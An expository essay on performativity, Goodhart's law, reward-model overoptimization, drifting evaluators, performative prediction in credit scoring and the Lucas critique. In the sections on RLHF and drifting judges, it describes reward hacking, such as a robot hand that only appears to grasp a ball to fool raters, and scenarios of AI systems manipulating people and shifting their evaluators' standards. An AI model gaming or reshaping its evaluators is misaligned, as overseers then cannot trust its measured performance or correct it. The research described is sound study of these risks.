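# Performativity and reflexivity: when optimized systems change their own evaluators

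## What it means for a system to change its own judge

A prediction, theory or measure is performative if it changes the thing it describes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, repeats the standard example from the sociologist Robert Merton, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Reflexivity is the two-way loop in which beliefs about a situation change the situation, which then changes the beliefs. Most of the older work on both ideas concerns markets and public policy. They also matter for anything people optimize, such as a credit score, an aircraft or a chatbot, because optimizing a system means changing it to get a better evaluation. If the system can also change its judge, a rising score may mean that the system has improved, that the judge has become easier to please, or both.

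### Target, proxy and evaluator

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and therefore announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students will probably respond with questions that waste everyone's time, and the class may learn less than before. In this example, the *target*, what the teacher wants, is learning. The *proxy*, the measurable stand-in for the target, is the number of questions. The *evaluator*, or judge, is the person, institution or model that judges how well things are going, here the teacher.

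The teacher in this story still wants learning, as she did at the start, and once she sees what is going on she can drop the rule. Suppose instead that after a year of constant questions she has come to believe that a noisy class is a good class. She would then have no reason to drop the rule, and she would report it as a success.

The first kind of trouble is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's own point was narrower, that when a government tries to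 use a stable relation in its data for control, the relation breaks down. This is close to the Lucas critique in economics, which says that relations estimated under one policy may fail under another because people adapt. The social scientist Donald Campbell had already made a point closer to the teacher's second year, warning that heavy use of an indicator tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

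Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy diverges from its target. In the *regressional* case, the proxy contains noise, so picking the highest scorers also picks the luckiest. In the *extremal* case, optimization reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and target no longer holds. Both can happen while everything outside the system stays the same. The other two cases involve something that changes in response. In the *causal* case, intervening breaks the link between proxy and target, and in the *adversarial* case, other people with their own goals break it.

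### The laboratory curve

The most careful measurements of Goodhart's law come from training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer. People are slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those choices by scoring each answer. They then train the first model to produce answers that score highly. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they normally add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, where developers generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The reward model's score is the proxy, and the human raters are the judge.

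In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimize against such a proxy before the results get worse. Using human raters would have required an enormous number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the "gold" model and whose scores they defined as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and served as proxies. The researchers then optimized against the proxies and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell. They called this decline overoptimization.

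To plot this they needed a scale for how much optimization had taken place. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, between the starting model and the optimized one, and took its square root as a distance, d. For best-of-n the divergence follows directly from n, as log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score then fitted a short formula:

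true score = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain declines. For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula was d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing runs with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of later runs with n up to 60,000. This is a good reason to take the curve seriously.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1 the true score is d − 0.1d². It reaches its peak of 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. (These are round numbers for easy arithmetic. A distance of 5 would take a best-of-n search over roughly 200 billion answers, and the largest search by Gao and colleagues comes to a distance of a little over 3.)

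Later research has mostly confirmed the pattern, including in settings where answers can be checked without another model's judgment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers training methods that skip the separate reward model, and finds that the reinforcement learning formula still fits when GPT-4's verdicts serve as the gold score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows accuracy on school mathematics problems rising and then falling as n grows, under several reward models. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal model's accuracy on 84 questions kept out of training dropped from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the proxy reward went up. That sample is small, but on a larger set of 320 questions the fully trained model scored 43 percentage points lower than it had before training, and its answers had become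 longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

The newest scaling law adds the amount of human preference data as a variable. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Since √K is the distance d, the gain rises in proportion to d until K reaches roughly log M, and going further risks overoptimization. Extra data helps only slightly because of the logarithm. If the maximum gain were simply proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, would raise it by only about 40%.

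Researchers agree less on whether the rise and fall has to happen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the same analysis contains other regimes, such as steady improvement and immediate decline, and that an imperfect proxy does not by itself force any one shape. A proxy that is wrong by the same constant on every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so it does no harm. Errors matter when they favor the kind of answer that optimization is moving towards.

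The judge stays the same throughout these experiments. Gao and colleagues used a fixed gold model, and so did Aouad and colleagues four years later, with a 70-billion-parameter model. The answers to the mathematics problems do not change either. Keeping the judge fixed was sensible, because researchers cannot measure how a proxy drifts from the truth while the truth is also moving. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setting did not capture any gap between the labels people give and what they intend. They also expected that models able to manipulate the proxy might break the trends, and advised caution in extrapolating.

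The standard remedy, which is to pause periodically, collect fresh human ratings and train a new reward model, relies on the same assumption. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, the reinforcement learning formula gives a final score higher by βd log k than a single round would. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β are the same in every round. With human raters, that requires people to judge in the tenth round as they did in the first.

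### A judge that drifts

Suppose instead that the judge grows more lenient as the system moves away from its starting point. To illustrate with invented numbers, keep α = 1 and β = 0.1, and let the judge add 0.5d to the score the work deserves at distance d. The recorded score is now 1.5d − 0.1d².

| Distance d | True score | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.875 | 3.125 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
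| 7.5 | 1.875 | 5.625 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

A developer who stops when the recorded score peaks will stop at d = 7.5, where the true score has fallen to 1.875. The true score was already that high at d = 2.5, a third of the way there. The recorded score is also the same at d = 10 as at d = 5, even though the system at d = 10 is no better than it was before optimization.

The recorded curve also has the same form that Gao and colleagues found, so a researcher with only the recorded scores would fit α = 1.5 and β = 0.1 perfectly and see nothing wrong. More generally, if leniency adds cd to the score, the recorded peak sits at (α + c)/(2β), where the true score is (α² − c²)/(4β). Once c reaches α, so that the judge's leniency grows as fast as the system initially improves, stopping at the recorded peak leaves no true gain. The peak moves because leniency grows with optimization. A judge who became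 half a point kinder to everything would not move it, though a fixed pass mark would then let more through.

### What can move

The straight line in that example hides several different processes, and they call for different repairs.

The people a system judges can change in response to it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly apocryphal story in which colonial officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and residents responded by breeding them. Performative prediction is the study of such effects in machine learning, where deploying a model shifts the data people later use to judge it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) distinguishes performative change, which the deployed system causes, from shifts that would have happened anyway, such as seasonal ones.

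Using a model can change the world it is tested against, even when nobody is trying to game the test. For example, an engineer might use an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind and make the model wrong.

A system can also change the evidence that reaches its judge. A teacher who alters grades makes the record false without changing what the students learned. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a larger case, in which a police force under pressure to reduce complaints and make the public feel safer ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

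Last, the judge's skill, incentives, tastes or purposes can change. A judge can lose the skill to tell good work from bad; Christiano imagines legislation that succeeds by weakening the public's ability to perceive problems. Incentives change in regulatory capture, where an industry steers its regulator towards the industry's interests. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, sketches a future in which tastes and purposes change. People use AI systems that flatter them, stop wanting to hear the truth about where this is going, and begin to excuse AI systems that spend resources on worthless ends ("who am I to judge?"). Judges whose purposes have changed will see nothing to repair, though those who have lost skill may recognize the loss and ask for help.

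### Fooling a judge and changing one

Tampering with evidence fools a judge without changing the judge's standards. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and altered the car's performance while they ran. The regulator's standard for a clean car did not change, so the US Environmental Protection Agency could still apply it when it learned of the trick in 2015. Gao and colleagues mention a smaller example, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The raters wanted a real grasp and would have marked the hand down had they seen it from another angle.

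Showing a judge old work again can often reveal whether the judge has changed or is being fooled. If its verdicts on a fixed set of items have shifted, the judge has changed. If they are the same as before but it passes bad new work, something is fooling it.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this into a monitoring method for companies that use one language model, the judge, to grade another. When the average grade falls, such a company cannot tell whether its product got worse or the supplier quietly updated the judge. Li sets aside items with human labels and has the current judge grade them again at regular intervals. Because those items never change, only a change in the judge can shift their grades. When Li swapped one version of Google's Gemini for another, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter grading prompt, it was right in 110 of 120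 runs.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Each wave contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea that stayed the same. Between the waves, the team used the first set of ratings to tune its selection of AI ideas. The second batch appeared better, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for the change in each person's rating of the unchanged idea. That rating rose by an average of 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the increase could be due to chance. The study is better evidence that a single round of expert ratings is unreliable than that the raters' standards changed.

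Neither study shows a system changing its own judge. In Li's tests the experimenter changed the judge, and Zhang and colleagues could not say why their researchers' ratings changed. Re-rating a fixed set of old items can reveal that a judge's ratings have changed, but finding the cause requires a comparison with judges who had no contact with the system. Such a change is not always for the worse. People may rate items differently because they have learned something, in which case the old labels may be out of date.

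### Will anyone notice?

The largest disagreement is about what happens when optimized systems change their own evaluators across a whole society. Christiano's essay is the best-known pessimistic account. He expects machine learning to make people much better at reaching easily measured goals, and expects those goals to diverge from what people care about, with profit increasingly coming from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. For a while, people will notice, improve the proxies and add restrictions. As the systems grow more complex, these repairs will themselves require systems optimized for easily measured objectives, and there may never be a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a different path to a similar outcome. In Jedlička's summary of their scenario, AI takes over human roles in the economy, culture and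 the state, and institutions slowly and more or less irreversibly stop serving human interests.

Jedlička objects that scenarios of this kind count only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies argue about new technologies, organize against them and sometimes reverse course, and a forecast in which nobody resists is bad sociology. The objection seems fair, but it applies less to Christiano, whom Jedlička does not discuss. Christiano expects popular pushes for reform and even expects some states to slow down, but he thinks the reforms will be badly aimed and those states will fall behind economically and militarily. The two therefore disagree about how strong the corrective feedback is, and historical examples alone do not settle that.

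Others emphasize time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI affects the world only as people turn it into products and organizations adopt them, and that each stage has speed limits. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point to the early internet, where worms caused billions of dollars in damage and people responded with better software, bug bounties and faster patching. They also concede that governments' record on investing in such defenses has been underwhelming. The follow-up is about misuse, where the harm is usually visible to the victim, so its argument applies only partly to judges whose standards are slipping.

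*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues most directly that time helps. People can study a slow problem as it unfolds and respond with better knowledge than they have today, perhaps with help from capable AI, and if everyone stands to lose, everyone has a reason to act. Issues in Science and Technology takes a position in between. It treats the decay of any measure under pressure as certain, and proposes institutions that look for it through independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and rules under which a benchmark expires unless somebody shows that it still works.

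Slowness helps a judge who is being fooled, because evidence accumulates against a fixed standard. It helps much less when the standard shifts along with the thing it measures, since each year's verdict then looks reasonable by that year's standard. Davidson's own sketch of the pessimistic case is an example of this second kind of failure, in which people ignore rigorous studies of their AI systems' failings because they no longer want to know. He considers such an outcome possible but not very likely, while Christiano considers it close to the default. Neither offers much evidence on how often real judges have shifted in this way or how many recovered.

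## Credit scoring: predictions that change the people predicted

A bank evaluates its credit scoring model by checking which borrowers repay, but the scores also affect repayment. The bank charges applicants with poor scores higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. The repayment record can therefore confirm a score that was wrong when the bank assigned it, making the model look better than it is. Other applicants learn what the bank rewards and rearrange their finances before applying, for example by closing a credit line, without becoming any more likely to repay. This can make a once-accurate model fail.

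Long before banks used machine learning, economists worried that forecasts could change the outcomes they predict. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and publishing a forecast p leads to the outcome R(p), where R has no sudden jumps. At p = 0 the outcome cannot be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be above it, so the two must be equal for some p. A forecaster who publishes that p will be right, but finding it requires knowing how people will react, which a bank that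 scores thousands of applicants usually does not know.

### The distribution map

The machine learning version of the problem comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in the original *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weight a scoring formula gives to income. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the population of applicants and outcomes that the bank will see once it uses the model with parameters θ. Standard machine learning assumes that this population is the same whatever the model. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss (its average error, by some chosen measure) on the population that its own use produces:

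PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the population it has produced, so a bank that retrains on its latest data gets the same model back. If predictions had no effect on people, the optimal model and the stable model would be the same. A bank can check for stability by retraining, but not for optimality, because its data do not show how people would have behaved under a model it never used.

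Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which here represents a borrower. A feature X is +1 for applicants who look risky and −1 for those who look safe. The chance of default is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, and the model predicts 1/2 + θX. The constant μ measures how strongly looking risky is linked to default without any model, and ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome, for instance through the interest rate.

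If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, 60% of risky-looking applicants default before the bank uses a model, so a model trained on past data has θ = 0.1. Using it raises their default rate to 63%. As the bank keeps retraining, θ rises to 0.13, then 0.139, then 0.1417, and converges to μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. At this value the model is stable, because the 64.3% default rate it predicts for risky-looking applicants matches the rate that results from using it.

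It is not the best model, though. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

| Model | θ | Predicted default rate, risky-looking | Actual rate | Loss from wrong predictions | Loss from chance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on past data | 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 0.0009 | 0.2331 | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0 | 0.2296 | 0.2296 |
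| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.0056 | 0.2194 | 0.2250 |

The optimal model overstates the effect, using 0.25 when the actual size is 0.175. This error raises its loss slightly, but the model more than makes up for it by making people more predictable. Even a perfect forecaster has a lower loss when probabilities are further from 50%, and the exaggerated predictions push default probabilities in that direction. Compared with the stable model, the optimal model causes about 3% of risky-looking applicants to default when they otherwise would not have, and prevents defaults among a similar share of safe-looking applicants, but the loss function does not count either effect.

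The optimal model would not last under routine retraining either. A bank that retrained on the resulting data would measure an effect of 0.175 and lower θ to match. Over the next few rounds, θ would drift back to 0.143.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining settled in the coin example because each round moved the model less than the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens more generally if ε < γ/β, where each constant is a rate of change:

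- ε, the *sensitivity*, is the most that the population can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The shift is the average distance by which one would have to move people's data to turn the old population into the new one.
- β, the *smoothness*, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data change by one unit.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the least curvature that the loss has as the parameters vary. If one pictures the loss as a bowl whose lowest point is the best model, a large γ means steep sides.

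If the parameters change by one unit, the population shifts by at most ε. That changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the loss-minimizing parameters by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and all of them approach a single stable model. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the original distance.

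Without such conditions, retraining can go on forever. Suppose a lender who predicts a default rate of one half or more becomes so strict that nobody defaults, while one who predicts a lower rate lends so freely that everybody does. A lender who starts by predicting no defaults will see everybody default, then predict that everybody will default, then see nobody default, and so on. No stable model exists here. The lender does best by always predicting one half, which is still wrong by one half each time. Perdomo and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, and retraining then swings between two extremes however weakly people react.

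### A simulated lender

To see whether this matters with credit data, Perdomo and colleagues built a simulated bank. They took the records of 18,357 borrowers from a public data set on Kaggle, a data science competition site. About 45% of these borrowers had defaulted. The bank predicted default from ten features with logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Applicants could change three features: the share of their credit they were using, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans.

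Each simulated applicant wants a lower predicted risk but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the change in their features. The best response is to shift each of the three features by ε times the weight the model gives it, in whichever direction lowers the predicted risk. A high ε means that features are easy to change. Whether an applicant defaults stays as it was in the original data, so the changes only game the model.

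Retraining settled within a few rounds at low ε but never settled at high ε. In a smaller version with two features, successive models swung back and forth at high ε, while the stable model at low ε was close to the optimal one.

The theorem turned out to be conservative. For full retraining, only one setting, ε = 0.01, satisfied its condition, ε < γ/β. The researchers also tried taking one small step per round, for which the theory sets a stricter condition. No setting satisfied that condition, but the procedure still settled at low ε. A bank's model may therefore settle even when the theory doesn't guarantee it.

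The experiment is weaker evidence about real lending than its use of real borrowers' data might suggest. The researchers simulated the borrowers' reactions with a formula, and assumed that every applicant knew the model's exact weights and responded at once. The experiment shows that retraining can settle or fail to settle in a problem that resembles credit scoring. Whether it would settle for a real lender depends on how borrowers actually behave, and the mortgage market offers better evidence of that.

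### A stable model can be a bad one

Stability can be a poor goal, even though Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that this distance can be too large for the bound to be useful. In its most extreme example, retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, but to the worst available model.

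The example has one parameter θ between −1 and 1. Using the model produces data with the value z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. (It can be negative, and lower is better.) Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, so that the condition for convergence holds. A firm that starts at θ = 1 has a loss of −0.25. It retrains on its latest data, finds that θ = 0.75 would have achieved −0.28, and switches. The data then change in response to the new model, and the actual loss is −0.14. Each further round of retraining also appears to be an improvement on the data the firm has at the time, but moves θ closer to 0, where retraining no longer changes the model and the loss is 0, higher than at any other value of θ.

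Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear their own opinions repeated and take this as confirmation. They also describe an extreme case in which outcomes match, on average, whatever the model predicts, so every model is stable. A lender in that position could predict any level of losses and retrain for years without finding a reason to change its prediction.

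*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a medical example. A hospital model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The death counts as a correct prediction, so the model's measured accuracy goes up. Retraining on this case then raises the predicted risk for similar patients. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a high predicted risk of readmission leads to extra care that keeps the patient out of hospital. A retrained model may then underestimate the risk for patients who do not get the extra care.

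Miller and colleagues propose estimating how people will respond to a model instead of reacting to the latest data. Their method tries out randomly chosen models, measures how the data shift with each, and then computes the model that should do best once people have reacted. On the same credit simulator, they compared this method with gradual retraining. With ε at 100, far above the range the theory covers, their method was only slightly less accurate than with almost no gaming, while gradual retraining stopped improving after about 10,000 samples.

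They also report higher accuracy at ε = 0.0001 and treat this as evidence that stable models do worse even when people barely react. That seems doubtful, because stable and optimal models should be nearly identical at such a low setting. The gap probably comes from how quickly each method learns. The result at high ε is more convincing, although the simulated applicants respond in exactly the linear way the method assumes.

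### Learning and steering

A lender can lower its performative risk by predicting its present borrowers better, or by changing them into borrowers who are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these *learning* and *steering*. If φ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a new model θ splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + (loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ))

The first term covers learning, and the bracket covers steering. Suppose that the lender in the coin example moves from the stable model to the optimal one. On present borrowers its loss would rise from 0.2296 to 0.2411. Once borrowers have reacted, the loss falls by 0.0161, to 0.2250. A test on past data would reject the new model, while a live trial that ran long enough for people to react would favor it. As Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) note in *Performative Power*, firms that choose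 models by live experiment take account of such reactions. They can therefore end up steering people without anyone having decided to. (On a recommendation feed, the thing steered may be what users like.)

How much a firm can gain this way depends on how much influence it has. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's *performative power* as the average distance by which it could move people's data if it took the most influential action open to it:

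P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is person u's current data, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. A firm that trains on existing data has a loss at most 4LP above the performative optimum, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the data. If P is zero, the firm gains nothing by steering people. The paper compares a firm in this position to a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price.

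Competition can reduce this power. In one of their models, applicants pick whichever of two firms treats them better, and at equilibrium neither firm has any power. In another, many firms share a population, each influences an equal part of it, and each measures its loss over the whole population. For the coin, the second model gives θ = 0.25 with one lender, 0.182 with two and 0.149 with ten, approaching the stable value of 0.143 as the number of lenders grows. If the lenders colluded, θ would return to 0.25.

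These results offer only limited reassurance. The second depends on each lender caring about its predictions for everyone. A lender that looked only at its own customers, and could count on keeping them, would choose 0.25 however many competitors it had. Personalization works in the other direction, since a firm that can treat each person differently can push each one as far as they are willing to go.

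Performative power is easier to measure than most quantities in this theory, because a single experiment gives a lower bound. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an online experiment in which consistently moving the top search result down reduced its clicks by as much as 66%. They imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its search traffic from Google, and 70% of those visits come when the site is in one of the top two positions. Allowing for a somewhat smaller effect in second place, they estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's search traffic. A similar estimate for a lender would require knowing how much borrowers change when their scores change, and how much of their borrowing goes through that lender.

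### How far the assumptions hold

The convergence theorem assumes that people respond smoothly, but loan decisions often have a cutoff. Applicants just below it have a strong incentive to make a small change, while those far below have no reason to try. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that if applicants are perfectly rational and fully informed, the population's response has sharp jumps. There can then be no stable model once some fraction of applicants does not respond strategically.

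Real applicants are less informed than that, which probably helps. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, points out that people seldom know the full rule an institution uses to judge them, and that researchers have not agreed on how to model what they do know. People with different, partly mistaken ideas about the cutoff may well respond more smoothly as a group than experts would. But their response also depends on rumors, advice and past decisions, not only on θ, so D(θ) describes it less accurately.

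Requiring a bowl-shaped loss is a further restriction, since the loss of a modern neural network generally does not have that shape as a function of its parameters. Later work has relaxed this requirement, for example by measuring sensitivity to a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Fybish and Susnjak also list convergence results for losses that are not bowl-shaped.

The credit simulator treats every change as gaming, but Podimata distinguishes changes to features that merely indicate creditworthiness from changes to features that cause it. Somebody who opens a credit card to look more established may not be a safer borrower, but somebody who finds steadier work probably is. A lender that treats both as manipulation discourages people from finding steadier work, while one that rewards both encourages them to open cards for appearance. To tell the two apart, the lender needs to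 know what causes default, which its predictive model does not provide.

The basic theory also assumes that the population moves to D(θ) immediately and stays there until the next model is deployed. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that loan applicants may need years to learn how to respond, and that the bank may need years more to see who defaults. They know of no solution for an institution that has to learn D(θ) from real deployments at that pace. Other versions of the theory, in which the population remembers earlier models, describe this delay but do not shorten it.

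### Estimating how people respond

A lender may be unable to tell from its ordinary records, however long it collects them, how much of a default came from the borrower's circumstances and how much from the interest rate. If an applicant's features fully determine the score, and the score fully determines the rate, the lender never sees two applicants with the same features pay different rates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that some randomness in the predictions can solve this problem, as can scores that come in coarse steps in some settings, because similar applicants then receive different treatment. The lender must also have recorded its predictions. Rejected applicants are a further problem because nobody observes whether they would have repaid.

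The problem is easier when the prediction affects only the outcome and not people's features, as in the coin example. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) focuses on this case because the general theory makes so few assumptions that finding an optimal model is hard. This restriction covers cases where a high interest rate causes a default, but not cases where applicants rearrange their finances.

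There is still little evidence. As of 2026, Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has measured a distribution map in the real world. Such a study would be expensive and possibly unethical, and it would cover only the models that someone had tried. Experiments therefore use invented data, or real data with invented reactions, as the credit simulator does. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to practice by applying its results to real data on how predictions informed job training assignments.

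Their theoretical result, also relevant to lenders, concerns how well an institution can learn about a whole population from a sample when both react to its predictions. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so a model could prove accurate for a bank's existing customers but fail on new ones. They also find that the more an institution changes the world, the less it can learn from it. However, retraining on data that the model has already distorted can sometimes improve the guarantees.

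### Detecting performative drift

A lender that sees its data change may not know whether its own model is responsible, since a recession, for example, can also raise defaults. Li's method for detecting drift in an AI judge, which has the judge grade the same old items again, does not work here, because a bank cannot have the same people take out the same loans again under a different model.

In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard monitoring tools could detect performative drift, the change in data caused by a model's own predictions. A tool that tracks the model's error rate missed this drift in every scenario, because people's reactions made the predictions come true more often and so the errors did not increase. Another tool, which tracks the data, reliably detected all but the weakest performative drift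 but could not distinguish it from drift with an outside cause.

Their own method, CheckerBoard, intervenes by setting the model aside for some incoming cases. It divides the range of a feature into bands and gives every case in a band the same prediction, regardless of the true outcome. After a fixed period it swaps the predictions. A lender might approve everyone in one income band and refuse everyone in the next, then reverse the rule. If applications rise in whichever band the lender has been approving, and the rise moves when the rule is reversed, the predictions are probably the cause.

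Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this method on simulated data and on three real data sets to which they had added artificial feedback. It detected the feedback almost every time in data on loans and water quality, except at the weakest setting. It failed on credit card fraud data, where fewer than two transactions in a thousand were fraudulent. When there was no performative drift, it still raised an alarm in up to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. That is high for a statistical test with a nominal error rate of 1%, though the researchers consider it low. The method also has to be used before the model and the population settle into a stable state. After that, the data stop changing and there is no drift to detect, even if people are very different from what they would have been without the model.

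The main practical obstacle is that the method requires deliberate mistakes. Few banks would knowingly lend to people who cannot repay, or refuse people who can, in order to study their own influence. Less drastic options are to vary the interest rate slightly at random or to leave a small group of applicants unscored. Fybish and Susnjak point out that leaving patients unscored raises an ethical problem for hospitals, since those patients may miss treatment that the model would have recommended.

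Randomizing interest rates can show how much a high rate contributes to default. It is much less useful for measuring gaming, because applicants adapt to the bank's rule before they apply, and the comparison group has heard the same advice as everyone else. To measure gaming, the bank would need applicants the rule has not yet reached, such as those in a region where it introduces the scoring model a year later.

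## Subprime mortgages: models and ratings that the market adapted to

Borrowers adapt to a bank's model in simulations of credit scoring, and in the US mortgage market before 2008, lenders adapted too. Lenders had begun selling most of their riskiest loans to investors, who judged the loans by a few recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit score. Over time, lenders stopped finding out much else about borrowers. Statistical models built on older loans then predicted far too few defaults. Economists had described this kind of failure three decades earlier, in an argument about inflation.

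### The Lucas critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to British data on wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1913. Later versions of this "Phillips curve" related unemployment to inflation, and large forecasting models built on them implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a government could not use such models to predict what would happen if it tried this.

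His example concerns output, which rises when unemployment falls. A producer who sees the price of her goods go up does not know whether customers want more of them or whether all prices are rising. Only the first is a reason to produce more. She therefore attributes a share θ of any unexpected increase to her own market:

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here τ² measures how much prices in individual markets vary around the general price level, and σ² measures how much the general level varies around what people expected. Across the whole economy this gives

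output above trend = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

where β is how strongly producers respond when they think their own price has risen relative to others.

Suppose τ² and σ² are equal, so θ is 1/2, and suppose β is 1 and people expect 2% inflation. An economist with data from this period will find that each point of inflation above 2% goes with output half a percent above trend. A government that trusts this relation will expect 4% inflation to keep output 1% above trend, and at first it will be right. Once producers expect 4%, output returns to trend but inflation stays at 4%. If the policy also makes inflation more erratic, the slope falls too. Tripling σ² cuts θ to 1/4, so the same surprise raises output only half as much.

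Lucas concluded that people choose their behavior in light of the policy they face, so changing the policy changes the relations that economists estimate from that behavior. He still thought the models were useful for short-term forecasting. Forecasters who kept adjusting their equations to recent errors predicted the next few quarters well, and he expected their predictions to improve. But he held that accurate forecasts under the present policy are no evidence about what a different policy would do.

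Estimates can also be too low. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit assuming that firms expected it to last, but a temporary credit gives firms a reason to invest before it ends. Lucas calculated that a credit typically available for one year and then absent for five might have about 4.5 times the estimated effect, though he thought a more realistic model of delays would give a smaller ratio.

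### When an old relation is still usable

*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) works out when a central bank can use an existing model to forecast the effects of its decisions. In the paper's theoretical economy, the central bank follows one of two rules, under which the money supply grows by an average of 3% or 13% a year. The public sees how fast money grows but not which rule is in force, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. A policy action has a direct effect, which a fitted model captures, and a further effect if it changes those beliefs. Leeper and Zha call an action *modest* if its direct effect is well within the normal range under the current rule, with a limit of about two standard deviations. Such an action gives people little reason to think that the rule has changed.

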